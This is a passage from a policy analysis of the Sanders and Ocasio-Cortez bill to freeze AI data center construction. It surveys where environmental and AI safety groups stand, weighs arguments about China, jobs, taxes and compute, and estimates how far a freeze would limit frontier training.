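Food & Water Watch is more specific in its March report. It wants one set of rules for data centers and another for AI, covering jobs, copyright, privacy, children, deepfakes, democracy and the distribution of economic gains. It also demands an end to public subsidies for AI data centers and to attempts to override local control. Mitch Jones, the group's policy and litigation director, told Brady that Congress could, for example, give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission more oversight, regulate water use, or apply existing environmental laws to data center construction.

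Other members of the coalition set different conditions for ending a freeze in statements that Food & Water Watch published in June. The Pennsylvania chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility wants a halt until the effects on health, the environment and infrastructure have been thoroughly evaluated. A good study might meet that condition. GreenLatinos wants strong federal regulations. MediaJustice wants communities to have "the power, protections, and accountability they deserve", which seems hard to verify.

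The AI Now Institute asks for a "time-bound" freeze but doesn't say how long it should last. It cites both the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which has no end date, and a proposal for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands as strong examples. If a freeze had a fixed end date, companies could wait for it to expire and lobby against new rules in the meantime. An open-ended freeze would give them a reason to accept a law, but if Congress deadlocked, the pause could become a ban that Congress never voted for.

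### How far the groups want to slow AI

Most of these groups want to regulate AI and spread its benefits, and slower AI development would be a side effect. Food & Water Watch accepts that data centers are "an important part of the internet" and says any benefits of AI should go to ordinary people. Its March report opens with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. But the report's closing demands include neither a limit on training nor a safety review of new models.

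Some critics oppose AI partly because they doubt it is worth the resources it uses. The AI Now Institute calls the technology "largely unproven", and Food & Water Watch calls it "faulty". These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the groups' warnings about lost jobs, though Food & Water Watch does so by arguing that executives use AI as an excuse for layoffs they want to make anyway.

Food & Water Watch advised Sanders's office on the moratorium. The bill is mainly about AI safety, a focus that Jones told WIRED "makes sense to me". In his own statement welcoming the bill, which appears in Common Dreams' *With First-of-Its-Kind Bill, Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium*, he discussed only electricity rates, water, farmland, the climate and the disruption of communities.

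## Where AI safety organizations stand and why they disagree

AI safety organizations work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, including harm from people losing control of systems more capable than they are. People in the field disagree about whether the moratorium bill, which is meant to slow AI development, would help or hurt their cause.

### What the organizations have said and done

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the U.S. Congress quotes two documents published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. One is a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. The other is a later statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. Quoting a group does not show that it supports the bill, and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders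 named no endorsing organizations when it announced the legislation.

The bill was one of three lead items in the Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, a March 2026 newsletter for more than 70,000 subscribers. The institute explained what the bill would halt and why its backers thought it urgent, but neither endorsed nor opposed it. It described the conditions for ending the freeze as safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment, omitting the condition closest to its own work, government review of AI products before release. A short news item is weak evidence of the institute's views, but the institute would probably have written it differently if it had decided to campaign for the bill.

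The institute was much more supportive of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles on topics such as human control, concentrated power and the accountability of AI companies. Its endorsers range from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, to Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". He was talking about the declaration, so his remark is not evidence that any of them, or the institute, supports a construction freeze.

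Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In March he discussed the White House's plan to regulate AI lightly at the federal level and bar states from passing their own rules. "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Carson was warning the White House that it might face Sanders's much harsher bill if its own plan failed, but he did not say he wanted the bill to pass. An endorsement might also be awkward for his group, which has received $20 million from Anthropic, a company that needs a great deal of compute.

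The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, is connected to the fight over data centers less directly, through a group it helped create called Humans First. Two people from the center incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Humans First started as a nonpartisan group with separate left and right coalitions, became a conservative group in April, and later organized a national day of protest against data centers. Jason Hausenloy, the center's policy lead, said in a personal capacity that Humans First was aligned with the center's mission. But the initial loan apparently came before the group began protesting data centers, and none of this amounts to support for Sanders's bill.

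There is less evidence about where three other organizations stand. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, co-organized a British protest with a left-leaning group in February, a month before Sanders announced the bill. Felix De Simone, organizing director of its American counterpart, PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy. He told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. That suggests some sympathy for the environmental groups' methods, but he was not discussing a moratorium. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at a San Francisco protest on March 21, where protesters asked for a pause in AI development, not in data center construction.

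The table also includes Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence; ControlAI, which lobbies politicians to prohibit superintelligence; and Encode, an AI policy group founded by young people. "Not established" means it is unclear whether an organization has taken a position, so it doesn't imply opposition.

| Organization | Closest evidence | Position on the moratorium bill |
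|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Explained the bill to subscribers in March 2026 | Neither endorsed nor opposed it in that newsletter |
| Public First Action | Its head called Sanders "plan B" | Not established |
| Center for AI Safety | Helped set up Humans First, which later protested against data centers | Not established |
| PauseAI | Co-organized a protest with a left-leaning group before the bill | Not established |
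| PauseAI US | Its organizing director draws lessons from climate campaigns | Not established |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Its president spoke at a protest for a pause in AI development | Not established |
| Stop AI | None | Not established |
| ControlAI | None | Not established |
| Encode | None | Not established |

On this evidence, none of the nine organizations should be listed as endorsing, partially supporting or opposing the bill. Individuals have made most of the arguments within the field and have been much more willing than the organizations to take sides.

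### A pause by agreement

Many people in the field want AI companies, or governments, to slow down together. That was the aim of the San Francisco protest, Stop the AI Race. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office the previous September. He wanted the company to promise to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi told Kai Williams, for Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, that he chose a request that the companies' leaders and employees could support.

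Sanders's office cited Hassabis in its March announcement, along with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The announcement included these conditions but understated their importance. Under the bill, American companies would have to stop building whether or not anyone else slowed down. The export ban would put pressure on other countries, but only after the United States had acted alone. Someone could therefore agree with both Hassabis and Amodei and still oppose the bill.

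AI employees asked for coordinated pacing in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei did the same in a September essay. Unlike coordinated pacing, a construction freeze could begin without agreement among developers.

Sanders has since proposed a pause aimed at AI development itself. On September 3, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements. This announcement names no endorsing organizations either, but the proposal is much closer to what AI safety campaigners usually ask for.

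### Why some people in the field would back a freeze

Part of a moratorium's appeal is that compute is probably the easiest input to frontier AI training for a government to restrict, and companies keep most of it in data centers. Developers can copy an improved training method from one computer to another in seconds, and a government would struggle to detect this. The construction of a large data center is harder to hide, and an inspector can check for it without knowing anything about machine learning.

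Nat Purser accepts that data centers are easy to see but doubts that they are a good point of control. Her employer, Public Knowledge, is not an AI safety organization, and she wrote her essay for Asterisk in her own name. She argues that nuclear weapons programs depend on rare materials that governments can track, whereas data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber-optic cable and chips. Only the most advanced chips are scarce enough to give one country much leverage. If she is right, the bill's export ban could matter more to AI safety than the construction freeze.

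A reader replied on Asterisk that Purser had underrated the export ban. With it, he wrote, the bill was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser granted that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. The reader also thought stricter chip controls would have little downside because China was already doing all it could to catch up, but Purser thought American leverage over chips was shrinking and wanted to save it for AI safety. The reader's description of the bill was fair in the spring but not after September, when Sanders announced another bill that would pause AI development directly.

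Supporters also want to reach more people. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The Stop the AI Race protest, the largest on AI safety in US history at the time, drew 200 people. Six months earlier, hundreds had attended a planning meeting about one data center in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of around 8,000. More than a hundred spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m.

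Another of Purser's readers argued that Sanders's bill could bring some of those people into contact with AI safety, because someone worried about electricity costs may listen to a warning about AI from a politician who takes that worry seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing construction, in which free-market economists and socialists work together despite disliking each other's politics. Alex McCoy, who then led the left coalition of Humans First, made a similar point in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He said people feel the economic problems now, but that "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films.

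There is also a more opportunistic case for an alliance. Some people who fear extinction do not think a moratorium is good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in return for a say in what it contains. A county official drafting a data center ban could add a clause that stopped companies from releasing untested AI models in the county. The clause might well fail in court, but officials and voters would have to think about what counts as an untested model. A ballot measure could do this even if it lost.

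The alliance between residents and AI safety campaigners is weakened by their different definitions of success. Moving a project to another county satisfies the residents but does nothing to reduce the extinction risk that worries the campaigners, and may increase it if oversight there is weaker. The alliance is more valuable if it leads to national rules on AI, but so far it has mostly produced local decisions about land.

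### Why others would not

Purser calls the bill a "double-bank shot", after the billiards shot that bounces off two cushions before reaching its target. Congress would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to hold back what AI can do. If either step works poorly, the bill would do less to restrain AI. For instance, companies would still have their existing data centers and could devote more of that capacity to research. Some critics who share Sanders's fear of superintelligence guess that even a full year without construction would delay the most capable models by only a few months.

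They also argue that those months would help only if researchers used them to make AI systems safer or Congress used them to pass good laws. A slowdown would not by itself retrain workers whose jobs had disappeared. Supporters can point to the bill's conditions for ending the freeze, but those would reassure only people who trust Congress to write the right laws under pressure from the industry.

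Critics who want a treaty object mainly that the United States would be acting alone. They would rather campaign for an international ban on superintelligence, with inspectors who check how data centers use their compute. A moratorium would instead limit the number of data centers.

The argument over political capital is about what advocates give up by supporting the bill. A group that persuades a senator to spend time on a construction ban may have to wait to discuss testing rules. Purser would like Congress to protect employees who report dangers and to create a well-funded AI safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. Others in the field would concentrate on telling legislators about specific threats, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon.

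How much supporters would give up depends on whether Congress would otherwise have passed any of Purser's proposals. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim writes that betting on technocratic solutions with real force is "optimistic, if not naive" in the current political landscape, and that populism may be the only way to get attention for existential risk. If he is right, the field may lose very little when a senator spends time on the moratorium. He was writing before the midterms, though, and Purser's proposals may have better prospects in a Democratic Congress.

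Some AI safety advocates also worry about their credibility. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and the research firm Heatmap found that water was the reason press accounts most often gave for local opposition to data centers. Williams argues that data centers use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure, and these advocates agree with him. They have spent years trying to persuade officials to trust their technical judgment, and they do not want to depend on an argument they believe is wrong. They could join the coalition without repeating that argument, but many people will still hear "data center moratorium" as an environmental demand, whatever Sanders says about superintelligence.

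Purser and her critic also argued over how much Sanders himself had encouraged that reading. She cited his February statement, which began with electricity and the environment and mentioned AI safety last. Her critic cited the March announcement, whose first line describes a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The critic had the better evidence about the bill, because only the March announcement accompanied it. Purser replied, correctly, that the bill's working provisions deal just as much with labor and resource use as with safety.

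Some critics would be happy for the bill to be introduced and then fail. They hope it will make a pause in AI development a respectable idea in Washington without turning the technology industry against AI safety or tying the cause to environmentalism. Their view is close to that of supporters who value the bill mainly as a way to build a coalition. Because the bill is unlikely to pass soon, much of the dispute is about how people will react to it.

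### Friction between the left and AI safety

Understanding AI reports that Trazzi and others at the San Francisco protest said happily that "we have Bernie on our side". Williams also describes several times when cooperation between AI safety advocates and the left went badly.

PauseAI organized a protest in Britain in February with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could end humanity, attended and called most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He complained that the other side of the alliance did not seem to be cooperating, though he did not object to alliances in general.

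Some people on the labor left are in turn uncomfortable with AI safety arguments. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Williams that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them see AI as the latest tool for automation and surveillance, and some think companies exaggerate its progress to attract investment, so they see no reason to fear superintelligence. AI safety advocates, by contrast, worry because they expect rapid progress. Both groups can want to stop a data center while disagreeing about how capable AI will become.

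They have also backed different candidates. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by Carson backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Candidates differ on many subjects, so these races do not show that the two sides split over data centers. But "plan B is Bernie" sounds even less like an offer of alliance because Carson's super PAC had opposed Sanders's candidate only weeks earlier.

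Williams repeats Wired's observation that many of the factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centers face almost no local opposition. A movement that wanted less compute would care about the factories too. Residents who oppose data centers mostly object to what is planned near their homes, and it is unclear how many would stay involved once the plan was dropped. Hashim thinks populism can help with catastrophic risk only if a lasting coalition cares about both everyday and extreme harms, and he writes that the foundations of such a coalition "look shaky".

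### Has the bill made AI safety a partisan issue?

The most serious fear among critics in the field is that Sanders's sponsorship will make AI safety a left-wing cause. Republicans would then oppose rules on frontier models as they oppose much else that Sanders supports, and every later bill would be harder to pass. Purser thinks this could happen, but she thinks the bill could also push Republicans to think harder about AI instead of going along with the Trump administration's preference for speed.

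The bill has no Republican sponsors in the House. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was sympathetic when asked about the proposal in the spring. "What they're getting at there is the real concern people have," he said, acknowledging the concern without supporting the freeze.

Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks state legislation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in March that there was "no clear partisan divide" in opposition to data centers. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, supported measures to restrain data centers and directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on the harms of AI chatbots. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists child protection, copyright, unemployment and religious objections among Republicans' reasons to be wary of AI.

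The best evidence against the fear that Sanders's bill would make opposition to data centers a left-wing position comes from Humans First. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported in June that the group was planning a day of protest under the banner of an "America First AI policy". On July 18, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Trump supporter who helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. She would have been an unlikely person to lead a national protest four months after the bill if it had already had that effect.

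At one of the protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, a reporter for Transformer found more than 30 protesters, including Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. None of those interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name. A local organizer had received emails from progressives who were uneasy about joining a conservative group. The protest showed that a conservative organization could bring together a politically mixed crowd, but it did not show that large numbers of Republicans had turned out for AI safety.

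Humans First, a nonpartisan project, began separating its left and right coalitions in April, a month after its public launch. Kremer said that official ties between partisan groups make it harder for their followers to trust them. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped start the organization, left because he wanted it to stay outside party politics. The split came soon after Sanders announced his bill, but Transformer attributes it largely to attacks that did not depend on a construction freeze. They targeted the group's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that many of the industry's allies regard as left-wing.

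The attacks continued after the group became openly conservative. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that David Sacks, the investor who has advised the White House on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Critics of the moratorium had feared that people like Sacks would say something similar about Sanders's bill, but he said this about a group led by a Trump loyalist. AI safety groups would probably face the same accusation even if they kept well away from Sanders. But Transformer reports that the group's turn to data centers increased tension with free-market conservatives, so the issue may alienate some people on the right whoever leads the campaign.

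Polls show little sign of a partisan split among voters over AI. In 2025, before the bill, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. A later poll by the AI Policy Institute, which Kremer cited to Transformer in the summer of 2026, found that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. The two polls asked different questions, so the slightly wider gap in the later one is not evidence of a trend. However, Democrats seem noticeably more hostile than Republicans to data centers, which is a reason for AI safety groups to be careful about making construction their main issue.

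Any backlash may be slow to appear among voters, since politicians often divide over an issue first. But the early signs among politicians do not fit a backlash. By August the administration had moved toward a more hands-on approach, with export controls on AI models it considered dangerous, and Sacks had stepped back to an advisory position. It would be a stretch to credit Sanders with either change. A congressional vote on safety rules for frontier models that did not cover data centers would be a better test. If Republicans who share Hawley's concerns voted against such rules and cited the moratorium as their reason, the critics would have been right.

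## The case against any national freeze

Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March, the Los Angeles Times reported. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea "idiocy", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*.

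The Trump administration wants data centers built faster. Its plan for AI legislation, released a week before the bill, would speed up permits and let data centers generate their own power, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Trump would probably veto a moratorium, according to Reason.

In February, before the bill existed, the Washington Post's editorial board called the proposal "Bernie Sanders' worst idea yet". The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* (2026) quotes the editorial's line that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good", referring to the English workers who smashed textile machines. According to Common Dreams, Sanders replied that Jeff Bezos owns the paper and that Amazon, which Bezos founded, plans to invest $200 billion in AI and robotics. The editorial had disclosed Amazon's investment. The conflict of interest is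 a reason to check the board's arguments, but it does not refute them.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that a freeze is the wrong remedy for each of the harms it is supposed to address. She argues that a bill about AI safety would require model evaluations and transparency, and that a bill about electricity prices would change how utilities divide their costs. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Omaar (2026) also accuses Sanders of distrusting technology billionaires except when they warn about AI. That charge is weaker, because people can reasonably give more weight to a warning that hurts the speaker's business than to a sales pitch.

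Opponents also say that a freeze would give China the lead in AI, lead to rationing of cloud services, destroy jobs and tax revenue, and delay the benefits of AI.

### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

Fetterman wrote that "a moratorium is China First" in a post quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* argues similarly that China would not slow down in return and that the leading country will set the international rules for AI, so the United States would also lose influence over safety. That should trouble people who support a freeze on safety grounds.

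Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, accepts that the United States is far ahead in compute but thinks the speed of adding capacity matters most. By his figures, China can finish a 100 MW data center in under a year, compared with about two years in the United States, and Chinese officials report that the country's AI computing capacity grew 146 percent in a year. He writes that China is short of advanced chips, whereas power and politics limit the United States, and that a moratorium would make the American problem worse.

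The argument assumes that China could get enough good chips to take advantage of an American pause. For now it has far fewer than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

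China can already build data centers but lacks the chips to fill them, and canceling a project in Texas would not supply those chips unless somebody sold or smuggled them to China. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* is therefore misleading when it claims that every server farm not built in Texas or Virginia "is one China gets to build first".

But Huawei's weakness would protect the American lead less during a freeze, because Nvidia's chips add to American capacity only if companies have somewhere to install them. Suppose the United States starts with 72 units of compute and China with 10, in line with Epoch AI's figures for their shares. If the freeze stopped all American growth and China kept growing by 146 percent a year, China would go from 14 percent of the American total to 34 percent after one year (about 25 units) and 84 percent after two (about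 61 units). This is close to a worst case for the United States, because Huawei's limited output makes it doubtful that China could keep up that pace, and American companies might still add some compute at existing sites.

The lead in model quality is much smaller. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, however, reports that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

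Test scores can make the race look closer still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top models, based on Stanford University's AI Index. A few percent on a test can still take months to gain. In July, a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on an independent index a day later, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

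A freeze of one or two years would therefore last longer than the average American lead in models, but China would not necessarily overtake the United States. American developers would still have their existing computers and would keep improving their methods. On Epoch AI's capability index, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lead is about eight points. If China advanced by 14 points a year, a freeze that halved American progress would nearly eliminate the lead in one year, while a freeze that cut American progress by a quarter would leave some lead for more than two years. China might also slow down, since its developers can learn from American models and would have fewer advances to learn from.

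Supporters reply that the bill addresses the race by banning hardware exports. Science and Power's *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill* complains that critics do not seem to have read the legislation. The complaint has some basis, since Reason's article lists the bill's main conditions but omits the export ban.

The ban could deny China a large amount of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A strict ban would rule out such sales, but it would not stop Chinese factories from making chips, and smugglers already evade existing controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

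Supporters also hope for an agreement between governments. Sanders has shared a stage with two Chinese academics to warn about the dangers of AI. His later bill to ban superintelligence orders negotiations, but the moratorium bill does not. The Examiner asserts that China would not reciprocate, but it cites China's national ambitions rather than a failed attempt to reach a deal.

The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* rejects the idea that America must match China's "indifference to local communities". It argues that the United States should show that a free people can govern powerful technology by deliberation. That is a reason to accept some risk of falling behind, but it does not reduce that risk.

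### Would banks, hospitals and schools run short?

The Data Center Coalition says that data centers support banking, air travel, telehealth and digital classrooms. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an op-ed in The Seattle Times, makes the same argument against a city freeze, noting that hospital records, payrolls and 911 dispatch systems all run in data centers. Bloomberg's editorial *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* (2026), which calls a national moratorium "a historic mistake", also mentions finance and health care.

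All of this is true, but existing data centers would stay open, so the argument assumes that ordinary users would outgrow that capacity or lose it to AI companies willing to pay more.

The more worrying possibility is that a freeze would let AI companies outbid other customers for existing data center capacity. This would probably raise those customers' costs rather than interrupt services such as 911. When a hospital's cloud contract ended, for example, the provider could raise the price because an AI company wanted the same space and power. A large bank could probably pay more, but a school district on a fixed budget might have to cut something else.

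A narrower definition of an AI data center would answer most of the objection, because companies could keep building for banks and schools.

### Jobs, taxes and investment

Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition said a moratorium would "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs" and cost local governments billions of dollars in tax revenue. He added that American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, WIBC reported.

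Both figures come from *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), a study that the coalition commissioned from the accounting firm PwC. The study counts direct, indirect and induced jobs. Direct jobs are in the data center industry itself. Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as construction firms and utilities. Induced jobs exist because workers in the first two groups spend their wages, for example in restaurants and shops.

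Only 603,900 of the 4.7 million jobs, about 13 percent, were direct. Not all of those were inside data centers, because PwC used a government industry category that covers web hosting and data processing businesses in general.

PwC has since published a new edition, *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which defines the industry more broadly, adds figures for 2024, and revises those for 2023.

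| | 2023, first edition | 2023, revised | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 603,900 | 1,004,780 | 1,005,080 |
| Indirect and induced jobs from operations | 3,454,600 | 2,609,390 | 2,778,900 |
| Indirect and induced jobs from capital spending | 619,760 | 1,100,110 | 1,711,120 |
| Total jobs supported | 4,678,260 | 4,714,280 | 5,495,100 |
| Tax revenue | $162.7 billion | $164.7 billion | $204.4 billion |

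The new definition added about 400,000 direct jobs for 2023 but hardly changed the total, because PwC moved existing activity between categories. The direct count therefore depends heavily on how PwC defines the industry.

A freeze would mainly threaten the jobs that depend on capital spending on construction and new equipment. Those jobs accounted for most of the job growth in 2024, while direct employment rose by only 300. McNeill's "hundreds of thousands" is therefore a plausible estimate of the jobs a freeze would disrupt. The 4.7 million figure is too high, because most of those jobs depend on data centers that would keep operating.

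Not every disrupted job would be lost, either. PwC warns that its results show activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created". Its model does not estimate what an electrician would do if a data center project stopped. Many electricians would soon find work if builders elsewhere were short of them, but more would stay unemployed in a weak economy. Permanent losses would be large only if the workers and money had few other uses.

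The tax figure has the same weakness. More than half of the $162.7 billion was personal income taxes and social insurance contributions, including those on wages at suppliers and in shops. Workers who found other jobs would still pay them. Property taxes came to $18.3 billion, and existing data centers would keep paying theirs. The loss would be more serious for a county that had planned its budget around a new site. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that data center revenue had helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower its car tax.

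The investment at stake is very large. Lacalle puts total AI capital spending in 2026 at $690 billion to $725 billion but doesn't say how much of it is for sites in the United States. He also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of American projects in the first half of the year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025) describes a boom of about $7 trillion, 40 percent of it in the United States, which would be $2.8 trillion.

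Reason notes that many analysts think this spending is propping up an economy weakened by tariffs and high borrowing costs. If they are right, a sudden halt could do damage well beyond the construction industry. But Reason also calls it credible that AI investment is a bubble. In that case, a freeze might trigger a crash, though it would also keep companies from spending more on buildings nobody needed.

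### Delaying the benefits of AI

Reason argues that AI companies make money only by offering people something worth more than its price, and that most Americans with retirement accounts own shares in the companies involved. The Post wrote that Sanders should "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers". On this view, a freeze does harm even if nobody loses a job, because it delays better tools, higher productivity and perhaps new medicines.

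A freeze could substantially delay the growth of American computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American capacity would otherwise have grown at that rate and a freeze stopped all growth, the country would have 40 percent of the compute it would have had without the freeze after one year, and 16 percent after two. People would keep the AI tools they already had, but companies could not offer them to as many new users or run models that needed much more compute.

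Opponents assume that these lost benefits would outweigh the harm a freeze prevented. Reason's point about prices does little to establish that, because it concerns buyers and sellers, and an AI service that benefits a customer may also eliminate someone else's job or raise a neighbor's electricity bill. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone may consider even a long delay to valuable products worthwhile, but someone who thinks that danger is imaginary has much less reason to accept one.

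Christian Britschgi of Reason observes that Sanders tacitly accepts that data centers will be profitable and lead to labor-saving technology. That is largely why Sanders worries about who will own the technology. In his reply to the Post, he said that AI must not benefit only "the billionaires who own it". But a construction freeze would not itself share the gains with anyone. Whether they were shared would depend on the laws Congress passed to end the freeze.

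## Would a freeze limit the compute used to train frontier models?

Some opponents warn that a freeze would make the United States lose its lead in AI, and some campaigners hope it would slow AI down. Both groups assume that halting construction would reduce the compute used to train the strongest models. For that to happen, the halt must stop the stock of working AI chips from growing, the shortage must reach the few companies that train frontier models, and those companies must then make their largest training runs smaller than they would otherwise have been. Nat Purser criticized this chain of effects in Asterisk as a double-bank shot. Recent data can be used to test each step.

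### The chips already running and the sites on the way

AI chips differ so much in speed that researchers count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier. Only 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips take months to install. If the American share of about 72 percent also holds for chips in operation, the United States had roughly 9 to 12 million H100e running.

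According to Epoch AI, the largest site by compute in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had the computing power of 1.1 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI's Abilene site was second, with 1.0 million. The largest site by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with 1,037 MW for computing hardware alone.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists five American sites under construction that should reach a combined 9.1 GW when companies finish them in 2027 and 2028. Two of them, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, already have about 2 GW of that. For comparison, all the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have about 15 GW today.

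Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, nearly enough to fill two sites the size of Colossus 2. If buyers had nowhere to install such chips in the United States, they would have to store them or use them abroad, which the bill's export ban would hinder. A halt in construction would therefore limit the US stock of compute, though how much depends on what the law lets companies finish or replace.

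### What each version of the freeze would leave

S. 4214 is the strictest version if courts treat replacing chips as "upgrading". The US stock of compute would then stay roughly at its level when the bill became law. It might shrink slowly if chips failed and their makers no longer sold the same model.

Under a freeze, owners could still get somewhat more compute from their existing machines. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so better scheduling could use some of the rest. Compute could grow more if courts allowed owners to fill empty racks in finished halls. At the end of 2025, the chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on equaled between a quarter and two-thirds of the operating stock.

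A halt that covered new buildings but allowed chip upgrades would leave electricity as the main limit. The stock of computing capacity could then grow only as fast as chips improved per watt. At recent rates, the single-site records for computing capacity and electrical power grow 3.3x and 2.3x a year, which implies that better hardware contributes about 1.4x a year. OpenAI's figures give a similar answer, since its electrical capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that chip efficiency would improve 1.35x a year, which fits the later data well, although its projection of 2.25x annual growth in the world's computing capacity was too low for 2025.

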